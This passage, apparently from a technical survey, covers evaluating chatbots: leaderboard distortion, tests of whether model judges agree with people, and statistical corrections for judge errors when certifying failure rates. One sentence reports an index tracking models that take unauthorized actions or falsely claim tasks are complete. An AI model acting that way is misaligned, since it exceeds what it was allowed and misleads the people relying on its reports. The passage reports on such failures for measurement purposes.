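| | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 40% of users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.78 |

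If everyone votes for the model they prefer, A wins 60% of the votes and leads by 70 Elo points, even though B does much more good on average. Collecting more votes would only make A's lead more certain.

Hesitation can reveal some of what is missing. People with a slight preference may sometimes vote the other way, while people with a strong preference rarely do. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, model this by assuming that a user who gets benefits $u_A$ and $u_B$ votes for A with probability

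$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u_A-u_B)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means that people vote more reliably for what they prefer. If $\beta$ is 10, the 60% vote for A only 73% of the time, and B wins with 56% of all votes. If $\beta$ is 50, they nearly always vote for A, and A wins. So more reliable voters can make the result worse, because their votes carry less information about how much they care.

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by a method's distortion. This is the average benefit of the best model divided by the average benefit of the model that the method picks, in the worst possible population and with unlimited votes. They prove that if each user votes once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

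$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many models. For $\beta = 10$ this is about 5.

The proof uses a population whose votes give no information about which model is best. With $\beta = 10$, suppose that 9% of users get a benefit of 1 from one special model and nothing from the rest. The other 91% get nothing from the special model and 0.02 from each of the rest. The minority almost always votes for the special model, and the majority votes against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of models splits the vote 50–50, even though the special model's average benefit is about 0.09 and that of each other model is 0.018.

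A Bradley–Terry leaderboard can have higher distortion than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above, or 25 for $\beta = 10$, and at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$. These bounds assume that the two models in each pair are drawn independently of each other. If some models meet particular opponents unusually often, the distortion can be unlimited, and Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Arena.

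An older voting rule, maximal lotteries, achieves the best possible guarantee. It picks a model at random, with probabilities set so that, on average, no rival would win more than half of the votes against the chosen model. The rule is useful for choosing a model but doesn't produce a ranking.

These are all worst cases, and the paper doesn't estimate the loss on a real leaderboard. The calculation also assumes that one person's benefit of 0.7 is comparable with another's, which is a moral assumption as much as a statistical one. Asking people how strongly they prefer a response would help, and Huang and colleagues similarly suggest asking voters how confident they are. But people use rating scales differently, so their answers still wouldn't be fully comparable.

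### Preferred or acceptable

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 points to every model's score doesn't change the formula's predictions, so Arena had to fix the scale by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114. No score on this scale marks a model as good enough. If every model on the leaderboard became more dangerous to the same degree, the scores might not change.

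Suppose voters compare the chatbot in the running example with a duller model on the same 400 prompts. The duller model's responses are all acceptable. Voters prefer it on the 32 prompts where the chatbot fails, but they prefer the chatbot on three quarters of the other 368. The chatbot wins 276 of the 400 votes, or 69%, which puts it 139 Elo points ahead. It still fails the certification test for a 10% failure rate, while the duller model passes the same test easily.

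A team that wants to know both how often a model fails and which model people would rather use can ask each rater whether each response is acceptable, and then which one is better. In October 2026, Arena expanded beyond preferences by adding an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims of completion in real sessions where models carry out tasks.

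## Testing whether a model judges as people do

A team that can't afford enough human labels may want to use a model judge for the rest. It then needs evidence that the model's verdicts match people's, which is the other meaning of "aligned with human judgement". The share of matching verdicts isn't enough to show this, because people also disagree with one another and there is no accepted standard for how much agreement is enough. One approach compares the model with individual raters. Another has the model skip items where its confidence is low and guarantees a level of agreement on the rest.

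### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model represents a group of raters about as well as a member of the group does. Their procedure, the alt-test, works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. On each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the rater left out.
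2. Credit the model with the item if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and credit the rater if the rater's share is at least as high as the model's. A tie credits both.
3. Let $\rho_{\text{model}}$ and $\rho_{\text{rater}}$ be the shares of items credited to each. Use a paired t-test to try to reject the hypothesis that $\rho_{\text{model}} \le \rho_{\text{rater}} - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a margin in the model's favour.
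4. Repeat this for every rater, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
5. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the raters.

The correction, which Benjamini and Yekutieli published in 2001, limits the expected share of false wins among all declared wins to 5%. It allows for dependence between the tests, which arises here because every rater's score depends on the other raters' labels. With three raters, the model needs p-values of at most 1.8% against two of them, or at most 2.7% against all three.

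At least three raters are recommended. With only two, leaving one out means comparing the model with a single person's labels, which may reflect that person's quirks. Calderon and colleagues find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, and the t-test needs at least 30.

The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On eight of the datasets, at least one model passed with plain instructions. That rose to nine when they also tried prompts with a few labelled examples. The result often depended on the exact question. In one dataset, experts answered ten questions about chatbot replies to queer teenagers. Every model passed on whether the reply was sensitive, and every model failed on four of the other questions. So a team that validates a judge on politeness can't assume the judge is also valid for safety.

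### A test of "not much worse"

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a group that includes all three inventors of the alt-test, calls the original a non-inferiority test. In clinical trials, researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not worse than the standard one by more than a stated amount. The claim is stronger when that amount is smaller.

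Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 when the raters are crowd workers, 0.15 when they are skilled annotators and 0.2 when they are experts. To see how much 0.2 allows, take three experts who give yes/no labels to 100 responses. Most items then cancel out. The model loses ground only where it contradicts all three experts, and it gains ground against an expert only where that expert dissents alone and the model sides with the other two. Say the model contradicts a unanimous panel on 14 responses, and sides with the majority against three lone dissents by each expert. Then

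$$\rho_{\text{rater}} - \rho_{\text{model}} = 0.97 - 0.86 = 0.11,$$

with a standard error of 0.04. The p-value against each expert is about 1.3%, so the model passes.

The margin is largest for experts because their labels are the most expensive. That makes sense for a literature review, but it is hard to defend for safety labels, since the price of a doctor's label doesn't make a missed overdose any less serious. Calderon and colleagues do say that the choice of margin may reflect how serious mistakes would be, and that any margin is valid if the researcher can justify it.

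The choice of margin can easily decide whether a model passes. Nearly every model examined passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and all of them failed on all but one dataset with margins below 0.05. In simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the raters passed with fewer than 50 items at a margin of 0.2, but did not pass at margins below 0.1. A team could avoid some of the argument over the margin by also reporting the smallest one at which its model passes, which is about 0.19 in the example with the three experts.

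### A judge that accepts everything

The alt-test can also pass a judge that misses rare failures. Suppose three raters label 100 of the chatbot's responses. All three reject the same five, and each rater also rejects three others that nobody else rejects, so each has the 8% rejection rate of the running example. A judge that accepts every response has a detection rate of zero. It disagrees with all three raters on five responses, and it agrees with the other two raters on the three responses that only one rater rejects. Each rater's advantage over the judge is therefore 0.02, with a standard error of 0.028, and the judge passes even at the strictest suggested margin of 0.1.

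Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw. In a dataset of news summaries, experts gave the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and the only model to pass on consistency was Mistral 7B, a small model that gave top scores about as often. They correct for the flaw by weighting each item by the inverse of how common its majority label is, so that the rejected responses together count as much as the accepted ones. The judge that accepts everything then fails at all three suggested margins. A team with few failures in its data should use this version and also publish the judge's detection and false alarm rates.

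### What three raters can represent

The t-tests in the alt-test account for chance in which items the team drew, but they treat the raters as fixed. A pass is therefore a result about these three raters. Suppose the model would beat only 30% of all possible raters. If each win depended only on the rater, a random panel of three would include at least two raters it would beat 22% of the time. Three wins out of three would show, at the 95% level, only that the model beats at least 37% of the rater population. If the model wins against every rater, the panel needs at least five raters for that lower limit to exceed half.

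The alt-test requires each rater to label at least 30 items, which makes it difficult to add raters. It therefore can't be used with the most precise design for estimating a failure rate, in which many raters each label a few responses. Omar and colleagues removed this requirement with a version that needs at least three labels per item, from any raters. Their test repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. The model passes if, with 95% confidence, replacing a human label raises disagreement, measured as one minus Krippendorff's alpha, by less than 10%.

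In simulations with four-category labels, a model that was better than the raters had an 88% chance of passing with 100 items and a 98% chance with 200. With yes/no labels, the chance with 200 items was only 82%, so a team with the running example's label format should plan for more than 100. In one simulation where the human raters tended to make the same mistakes as each other and the model did not, the original alt-test passed 18% of the models that were worse than the raters, compared with 2% for the new version.

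A rare check of the test against known answers gave encouraging results. It used an image dataset with correct labels, which human annotators matched 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Newer models still often fail. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with the default prompt, and in 95 with the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination. The second figure somewhat overstates performance because each model had several attempts.

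A model can also pass when tested against the whole pool of raters but fail against some groups within it. On DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with recorded rater demographics, four models passed when tested on labels drawn from all raters. When tested separately on labels from each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters. These failures are a warning sign more than proof of misalignment, because a judge with a 95% chance of passing each of 13 independent tests would pass all of them only about half the time, and all three failures rest on the same 22 people's labels.

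Neither test rewards a judge for reflecting a range of opinion. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always gives the majority label gets the best possible score on their measure. Both tests also take the labels as given, so forcing annotators to choose one answer when more than one is reasonable distorts the results.

### Letting the judge abstain

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, don't require the model to judge everything. Their judge compares two responses to a prompt $x$, picks the better one, and gives a confidence score $c(x)$. If the score is below a threshold $\lambda$, the judge abstains. The aim is to choose $\lambda$ so that

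$$\Pr\big(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of disagreement the team will tolerate. The team chooses $\lambda$ using a calibration set, and the method limits the chance of an unlucky choice to $\delta$.

For each possible threshold, the team counts the $n$ calibration items on which the judge is confident enough, and the $k$ of those on which it disagrees with people. The upper limit on the true disagreement rate is the largest $R$ for which

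$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(n,R) \le k\big) \ge \delta.$$

This is the same exact calculation that gave the running example its upper limit of 10.6%, with disagreements in place of failures. Here is a hypothetical case with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%:

| Threshold | Confident items | Disagreements | Upper limit on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 14 | 9.9% |
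| 0.85 | 300 | 27 | 11.5% |

The team starts at the strictest threshold and works down until the upper limit first exceeds 10%, then keeps the last threshold that passed, here 0.90. This method, called fixed-sequence testing, needs no Bonferroni correction even if the team tries many thresholds, because the order is fixed and the first failure ends the search. The team can end on a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, and the probability of that is at most $\delta$.

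The guarantee works with any confidence score, but a poor score makes the judge abstain too often. Models tend to be overconfident about whether people will agree with them. When GPT-4 Turbo judged summaries of online posts, the average gap between its confidence and actual agreement was about 20 percentage points, whether Jung and colleagues used the model's own probabilities or asked it to state its confidence. Their "simulated annotators" method reduced the gap to 3.9 points. They showed the model five preferences from one real rater and asked for its verdict, did the same for four other raters, and averaged the five sets of probabilities.

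Imitating five people, as the name suggests the model does, explains only part of the improvement. When Jung and colleagues replaced the raters' preferences with coin flips, the gap still fell to 7.9 points, so about three quarters of the improvement remained. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking the question several times with different examples and checking whether the answer changes.

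To save money, they also arranged three models in a cascade. Mistral 7B judged first, passed the items it was unsure about to GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 passed its own doubtful items to GPT-4 Turbo. They tested this on the summaries with 500 calibration items, a target of 90% agreement and a $\delta$ of 10%, and repeated the experiment with 1,000 random splits of the data:

| Method | Items judged | Runs that reached 90% agreement |
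|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo judges when its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, with the lowest threshold whose observed disagreement is under 10% | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third method fails about half the time because it doesn't allow for sampling error. If the calibration items show just under 10% disagreement, the true rate is about as likely to be above 10% as below it. The exact bound fixed this, and the models still judged almost as many items. These models are now old, and newer ones may well judge more items at the same target, but the reasoning behind the bound doesn't depend on the model.

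### What the 90% covers

The guarantee is about agreement with the majority label, so the judge can be counted as right about a summary even if two of five raters disagree with it. The guarantee also covers only the items that the judge answered. In the summary experiment, that was 55.7% of the items, and a team that quoted "90% agreement" without that figure would badly mislead its readers. Jung and colleagues found that their judge tended to abstain on items that people also consider subjective. This is sensible, but it means that people still have to label the harder items.

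The 90% agreement is an average over the items the judge answers. If a tenth of those items concern medicine, the judge could match people on only half of the medical items and still reach 90% overall by matching people on 94.4% of the rest. If the team needs a guarantee for medical questions, it has to calibrate on those separately. It also needs a new calibration set for each new version of the chatbot, because the guarantee covers only items from the same distribution as the calibration items.

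The judge that accepts everything is also a problem here. Jung and colleagues studied preferences between two responses, where neither answer is rare. If a team applied their procedure to yes/no labels and 8% of responses failed, this judge would disagree with people on about 40 of 500 calibration items. The upper limit on the disagreement rate would be just under 10%, so the team could certify 90% agreement with no abstentions. The team would need a separate guarantee for the responses that people reject.

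### When confidence does not track disagreement

Working down from the strictest threshold makes sense if people disagree less with the judge's more confident verdicts. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that this may not be true. They grouped GPT-4's verdicts by confidence, using the data from *Trust or Escalate* and another 500 examples. Agreement with people did not always rise with confidence, whether confidence was measured by the model's own probabilities or by simulated annotators. With 500 examples spread over several groups, chance could explain some of the dips, but nothing in the earlier work shows that such dips can't occur.

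The objection seems to weaken the method's usefulness more than its guarantee. If the team fixes its list of thresholds in advance, the argument for fixed-sequence testing holds whether or not disagreement rises steadily as the threshold falls. But a cluster of very confident mistakes can stop the search at the first step, and the judge then answers nothing, even though a lower threshold would have met the target. The dips would also mislead anyone who assumes the most confident verdicts are the safest.

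Jin and colleagues propose learning the confidence score from human labels. They query the judge many times with different sets of example preferences and feed the resulting probabilities into a small neural network, which outputs a score $C$. They train the network on pairs of items, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't. A pair counts as an error if

$$C(\text{agreed}) < C(\text{disagreed}) + \gamma,$$

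so the network has to put the agreed item ahead by at least the margin $\gamma$. They prove that the share of new pairs in the wrong order is, with high probability, at most the share of training errors plus a term that depends on the network's complexity. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks that term but makes training errors more common, so their method adjusts $\gamma$ during training. They report that the learned score met target agreement levels more often across several datasets and judges.

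The proof assumes that the training pairs are independent. A team with 500 labelled items can form tens of thousands of pairs, but most will share items with other pairs, so the bound doesn't apply to the full set. The bound also limits only how many pairs are in the wrong order overall, so the errors could still cluster among the highest-ranked items. The team also needs fresh labels to choose the threshold.

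### What average agreement can hide

Agreement figures usually mix easy items with hard ones. Suppose five raters label each of the 400 responses in the running example, and they are unanimous on 340 and split on 60. A model judge matches the majority on 335 of the unanimous responses and 33 of the split ones. Its overall agreement is 368 out of 400, or 92%, but its agreement on the split responses is 55%, only slightly better than chance. One of the five raters, chosen at random, would match the majority on at least 60% of those responses.

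Checking for this requires several labels per item, which few datasets have. One exception is the dataset in *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026). Professional script writers wrote everyday dialogues, such as a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe, and models proposed the next turn at each point. Five people rated each of 30,715 proposed turns for content, style and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. When Subasic and colleagues compared single model judges with these ratings, they found the judges unreliable. A combination of judges fitted to human ratings had a correlation with people about 30% higher in relative terms, which would raise a correlation from 0.40 to 0.52, for example. An average correlation still doesn't show which turns the judges got wrong.

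A judge can also score responses reasonably well on average but be poor at the decision a developer wants it to make. Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and use a judge to pick the best. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 at this task on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-5 scored every response from 0 to 100, and its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. But its choices achieved only 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect choices would have achieved. It picked the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

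Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts get good responses from every model and others get poor ones. Detecting this raises a judge's correlation but doesn't help it choose among responses to the same prompt. About 81% of the variance in the reference scores lay between prompts, and the correlation within prompts was only 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so it gave both responses the same score in about two thirds of the pairs.

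When the judge compared two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs, and the judge captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. Those pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful response, which inflated the result, and Landesberg found that the gains did not always carry over to choosing among four responses. Landesberg also used the reference scores that came with the dataset instead of collecting new human labels, so the study is better evidence of how an average can mislead than of how well GPT-5 agrees with people. A team can run the same check with its own raters by having them rank several responses to each prompt, then counting how often the judge picks their favourite.

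## Combining a few human labels with many from a model

A model judge that agrees well with people still makes mistakes, and averaging its labels doesn't cancel them out. A team can correct for these mistakes if people label some of the same responses. Suppose a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% labels 10,000 of the chatbot's responses, and people and the judge both label another 500.

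### Why the judge's own average is biased

The judge flags 90% of failures and 5% of other responses, so if the chatbot's true failure rate is 8%, the judge flags 11.8% of all responses. As the team adds more judge labels, its estimate converges on 11.8% rather than 8%. This judge overstates any failure rate below one third, where false alarms outnumber missed failures, and understates any rate above it.

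A lenient judge is more dangerous. If it catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, it flags only 6.9% of responses from a chatbot that fails 10% of the time. A team that treated 10,000 of the judge's labels as human labels would certify that chatbot almost every time.

When a team compares two models, the bias cancels only if the judge makes the same errors on both. Suppose two chatbots each fail 8% of the time, but the judge's false alarm rate is 5% on one and 7% on the other, perhaps because it is biased against short answers. The judge flags 11.8% of the first chatbot's responses and 13.6% of the second's. With 10,000 labels each, that gap is almost four standard errors, even though the chatbots fail equally often.

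A model judge that agrees closely with people can still produce false findings. Arawjo simulated studies that ran significance tests on raw judge scores. For ratings on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement coefficients were between 0.80 and 0.90, a level researchers call "almost perfect". For yes/no labels, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81. This is probably because a small systematic bias reaches significance more easily when the judge's scores contain little random noise.

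### Inverting the judge's error rates

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in medical screening. If $q$ is the share of responses that the judge flags, $D$ its detection rate and $F$ its false alarm rate, then

$$\hat\theta = \frac{q - F}{D - F} = \frac{0.118 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 8\%.$$

The team has to estimate $D$ and $F$ from the responses that people also labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance behind it is

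$$\frac{1}{(D-F)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{N} + \theta^2\,\frac{D(1-D)}{n_{\text{bad}}} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{good}}}\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of judge labels, and $n_{\text{bad}}$ and $n_{\text{good}}$ are the numbers of responses that people rejected and accepted. Suppose people rejected 50 of the 500 responses. The standard error is then about 1.2 points, and about 80% of the variance comes from the last term, the uncertainty about the false alarm rate. Another 10,000 judge labels would hardly help.

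Lee and colleagues tested the interval in simulations with a weaker judge, using 1,000 judge labels and 200 calibration labels. The interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals computed from the judge's raw average almost never contained it, except where the two kinds of error happened to cancel out.

The inversion can still be less precise than the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for when it is more precise, assuming unlimited judge labels. If the failure rate is 8%, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad responses must be about 94% accurate to meet the condition. Below about 85%, such a judge doesn't help at any failure rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so whether the inversion helps depends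 on the task as well as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

The other common repair doesn't need the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and co-workers introduced in 2023, starts with the judge's average and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the responses that have both. In the example, people rejected 10% of the 500 responses and the judge flagged 13.5% of them, so the estimate is

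$$11.8\% + (10\% - 13.5\%) = 8.3\%.$$

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human average and gives the judge a weight $\lambda$ that the team estimates from the data:

$$\hat\theta = 10\% + \lambda\,(11.8\% - 13.5\%).$$

Here the best weight is about 0.62, which gives 8.9%. If the judge's labels were unrelated to people's, the best weight would be zero and the team would use only the average of its human labels.

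| Method | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw average | 11.8% | 0.3 points, plus an unknown bias |
| 500 human labels alone | 10.0% | 1.3 points |
| Inversion | 8.0% | 1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8.3% | 1.1 points |
| PPI++ | 8.9% | 0.9 points |

The inversion gives the lowest corrected estimate because it uses the human labels only to measure the judge. People rejected 10% of a random sample, which is direct evidence about the failure rate, but the inversion doesn't use it.

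How much PPI++ gains depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between human and judge labels. With $n$ human labels among $N$ responses that the judge has labelled, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}.$$

Even with unlimited judge labels, the effective sample size can't exceed $n/(1-\rho^2)$, where $n$ is the number of human labels and $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human labels. If $\rho$ is 0.7, $\rho^2$ is 0.49, so the judge can at best about double the effective number of human labels.

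For a judge with fixed error rates, $\rho^2$ falls as failures become rarer:

| True failure rate | Agreement with people | $\rho^2$ | Most that each human label can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.72 | 3.6 labels |
| 8% | 94.6% | 0.51 | 2.0 labels |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.13 | 1.15 labels |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.015 | 1.02 labels |

The judge is the same in every row, and its percent agreement rises slightly. But at a failure rate of 0.1%, nearly all its flags are false alarms, so it saves almost no human work.

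Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4, which gave about 1.5 times the effective sample size in simulations, and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using. Arawjo also asks for at least 15 human labels per condition, preferably 30. That is too few for rare failures, since 30 responses from this chatbot would contain two or three. If the judge happened to match people on all 30, the method would treat it as perfect, although it could still disagree with them on nearly 10% of responses. (Arawjo suggests adding two made-up disagreements in that case, one in each direction.)

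The inversion does have one advantage, which is that it can reuse calibration labels from a chatbot with a different failure rate. Suppose the team's labels come from an older chatbot that failed 20% of the time. People rejected 20% of its responses and the judge flagged 22%, so prediction-powered inference subtracts only 2 points from the 11.8% flagged for the new chatbot and gives 9.8%. The inversion still gives the correct 8%, because the judge's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But if the old failures were more blatant and the judge catches only 70% of the new ones, the error rates no longer carry over, and the inversion gives 6.1% instead of 8%.

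### The noisy certification test

Feng and colleagues turned the inversion into a certification test. They convert the threshold on the failure rate, $\theta_0$, into a threshold on the share of flagged responses, $q_0 = F + (D-F)\,\theta_0$, and then subtract a margin. The team certifies the chatbot if the judge flags less than

$$q_0 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{N} + \theta_0^2\,\frac{D(1-D)}{n_{\text{bad}}} + (1-\theta_0)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{n_{\text{good}}}}.$$

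For a 10% threshold and a 5% error level, $q_0$ is 13.5% and the margin is just under 1.8 points. The judge therefore has to flag less than about 11.7% of the 10,000 responses, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of about 7.9%. With only the team's 500 human labels and the same normal approximation, the limit would be 7.8%, so the 10,000 judge labels raise it by about a tenth of a point.

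PPI++ does better with the same data. At a failure rate of 10%, $\rho^2$ is 0.56, the 500 human labels are as informative as about 1,065 would be without the model's labels, and the limit is about 8.5%. Feng and colleagues also found that prediction-powered methods typically had more power than theirs. They accept lower power because their test gives the judge's two error rates, which help a team choose or improve a judge. The rates are worth publishing for that reason, but the team can still use PPI++ for the decision.

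The chance of certification for several true failure rates, again using normal approximations, is:

| True failure rate | 500 human labels | With 10,000 judge labels | Same judge, error rates known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 17% | 20% | 81% |
| 8% | 43% | 47% | over 99% |
| 7% | 76% | 75% | over 99% |
| 5% | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |

For good chatbots the judge slightly reduces power. Feng and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their test beats the direct one only if

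$$(D-F)^2 > \frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}\left[\theta_0^2\,\frac{D(1-D)}{\theta} + (1-\theta_0)^2\,\frac{F(1-F)}{1-\theta}\right].$$

With this judge the condition holds only for true failure rates above about 8%. (With 500 human labels the crossover is nearer 7%, as the table suggests.)

The last column shows the result for what Feng and colleagues call the oracle, a judge whose error rates the team knows exactly. The limit on the corrected failure rate would then be 9.3%. Feng and colleagues prove that estimating the error rates always reduces statistical power, and none of the practical methods they tried, including PPI++, matched the oracle. Most of the judge's potential benefit is therefore lost because the team has to estimate its error rates.

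#### The finite-sample claim

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the false certification rate to 5% plus terms proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{bad}}}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{good}}}$, with unspecified constants. This is weaker than the "finite-sample" control they say their test guarantees. With 50 human-labelled failures, $1/\sqrt{50}$ is 0.14, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out an error rate well above 5%. The formula rests on a normal approximation, and they warn in their limitations section that this may be inaccurate when failures are rare or the calibration set is tiny.

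In the worked case the approximation is probably conservative, because overestimating the false alarm rate also widens the margin. When failures are rarer, it badly understates the risk of false certification. Suppose the threshold is 1%, the 500 human labels include five failures, and the judge has a detection rate of 70% and no false alarms. The judge catches all five failures about 17% of the time. The team then estimates the detection rate as 100%, and the formula treats that estimate as certain, so a chatbot that fails exactly 1% of the time passes in about 95% of such cases. The overall risk of false certification is about 16%, three times the stated level.

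The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team could have drawn. In the example with the 10% threshold, if the judge happens to raise 32 false alarms on the 450 good responses instead of the expected 22 or 23, a chatbot at exactly 10% passes more than a third of the time. If the team reuses this calibration set for twenty versions, the same bad luck affects all twenty tests.

### The factor-of-two limit

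The newest models are often at least as capable as the judges available to grade them. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

For yes/no labels, simple counting shows why. Take a chatbot that fails on 8 of every 100 responses. A judge that accepted everything would be right 92 times. Each failure that a judge correctly flags adds one to that score, and each false alarm takes one away. A judge that is right at most 92 times must therefore raise at least as many false alarms as correct flags. At best it flags all 8 failures along with 8 good responses. Its $\rho^2$ is then

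$$\frac{1-2\theta}{2(1-\theta)} = 0.46,$$

so each human label is worth at most 1.84. As failures become rarer, the largest possible $\rho^2$ approaches one half and the gain approaches a factor of two. (This leaves out a judge that is wrong so reliably that the team could simply reverse its verdicts.)

The judge in the worked case agrees with people on 94.6% of responses, more than the chatbot's 92% success rate, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but it still barely doubles the effective number of human labels. Dorner and co-workers found that the savings in their experiments were smaller than the theoretical limit. A judge can avoid the limit if it has an advantage over the chatbot, such as a reference answer written by an expert, or if checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

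### Deciding how many labels to collect

A team can use the same formula to plan a study. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, starts with $n^*$, the number of human labels that a study without a judge would need. If the judge labels $N$ responses, the number that people have to label is

$$n = \frac{N}{1+\dfrac{N/n^*-1}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

In Kim's example, the target is the precision of $n^* = 200$ human labels alone, and $\rho^2$ is 0.7. With 2,000 judge labels, 65 human labels are enough. More judge labels cannot reduce this number below $n^*(1-\rho^2) = 60$.

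For a chatbot that fails 8% of the time, the 10% threshold requires 1,300 human labels. Adding 10,000 labels from the judge in the worked case would cut that to about 680. This plan depends on knowing $\rho^2$ in advance, and a pilot with 100 responses would contain about eight failures, which is very little data for estimating it. If the true value were 0.3 instead of 0.51, the 680 human labels would be only as informative as about 945 without the judge, and the power would fall from 80% to 67%. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value, which seems wise.

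Human labels are also more useful where the judge is less reliable. Kim considers 1,000 responses, half from a type with a $\rho^2$ of 0.8 and half from a type with 0.3. Labelling 33 of the first type and 61 of the second, 94 in total, gives the precision of 200 human labels. Labelling both types at the same rate would take about 101, so the saving is fairly small. In Kim's other examples, the saving reached 12.9% when the judge was very good at one type and poor at the other.

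### Choosing responses as the results come in

The factor-of-two argument assumes that human labels are a simple random sample. The team can do better by sending more of the flagged responses to people, because about 39% of the flags from the judge in the worked example are wrong, while fewer than 1% of the responses it accepts are failures. The best split would take 41% of the human labels from flagged responses, although only 11.8% of all responses are flagged. Given unlimited judge labels, 500 human labels split this way would give an estimate as precise as about 1,850 randomly chosen human labels would without the judge, compared with about 1,020 if the team chose the 500 purely at random.

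Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, learn where to send people during the study. When a response arrives, several model judges label it. From earlier human labels, the method predicts what a person would say and how uncertain that prediction is. It then sets a probability $\pi$ of asking a person, which is higher when the prediction is more uncertain, and lets chance decide. In its simplest form, each response contributes

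$$f + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y-f),$$

where $f$ is the prediction, $Y$ is the human label, and $R$ is 1 if a person labelled the response and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $\pi$ makes up for similar responses that nobody checked, so the average is correct however bad the predictions are. Every response needs some minimum chance of a human check. Otherwise a type of failure that all the judges miss could stay out of the human sample entirely.

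The result is a confidence sequence, so the team can stop labeling as soon as the interval is narrow enough. Gao and colleagues tested the method by estimating how often a DeepSeek model agreed with human votes on Chatbot Arena. To reach an interval 10 points wide, it needed about 870 human labels, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method.

That saving is relative to other methods that allow continuous checking. A human-only study with a fixed sample size would need only about 360 labels to produce an ordinary interval of the same width. A team that can commit to a sample size beforehand should do so.

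Gao and colleagues also used simulations to compare ways of choosing responses for human labeling. Their learned rule needed about 10% fewer human labels than random selection. Choosing responses on which the judges disagreed was markedly worse than random selection. The useful quantity is uncertainty about the human label, and judges can disagree about a response on which people would agree.

### Using outside knowledge about the judge

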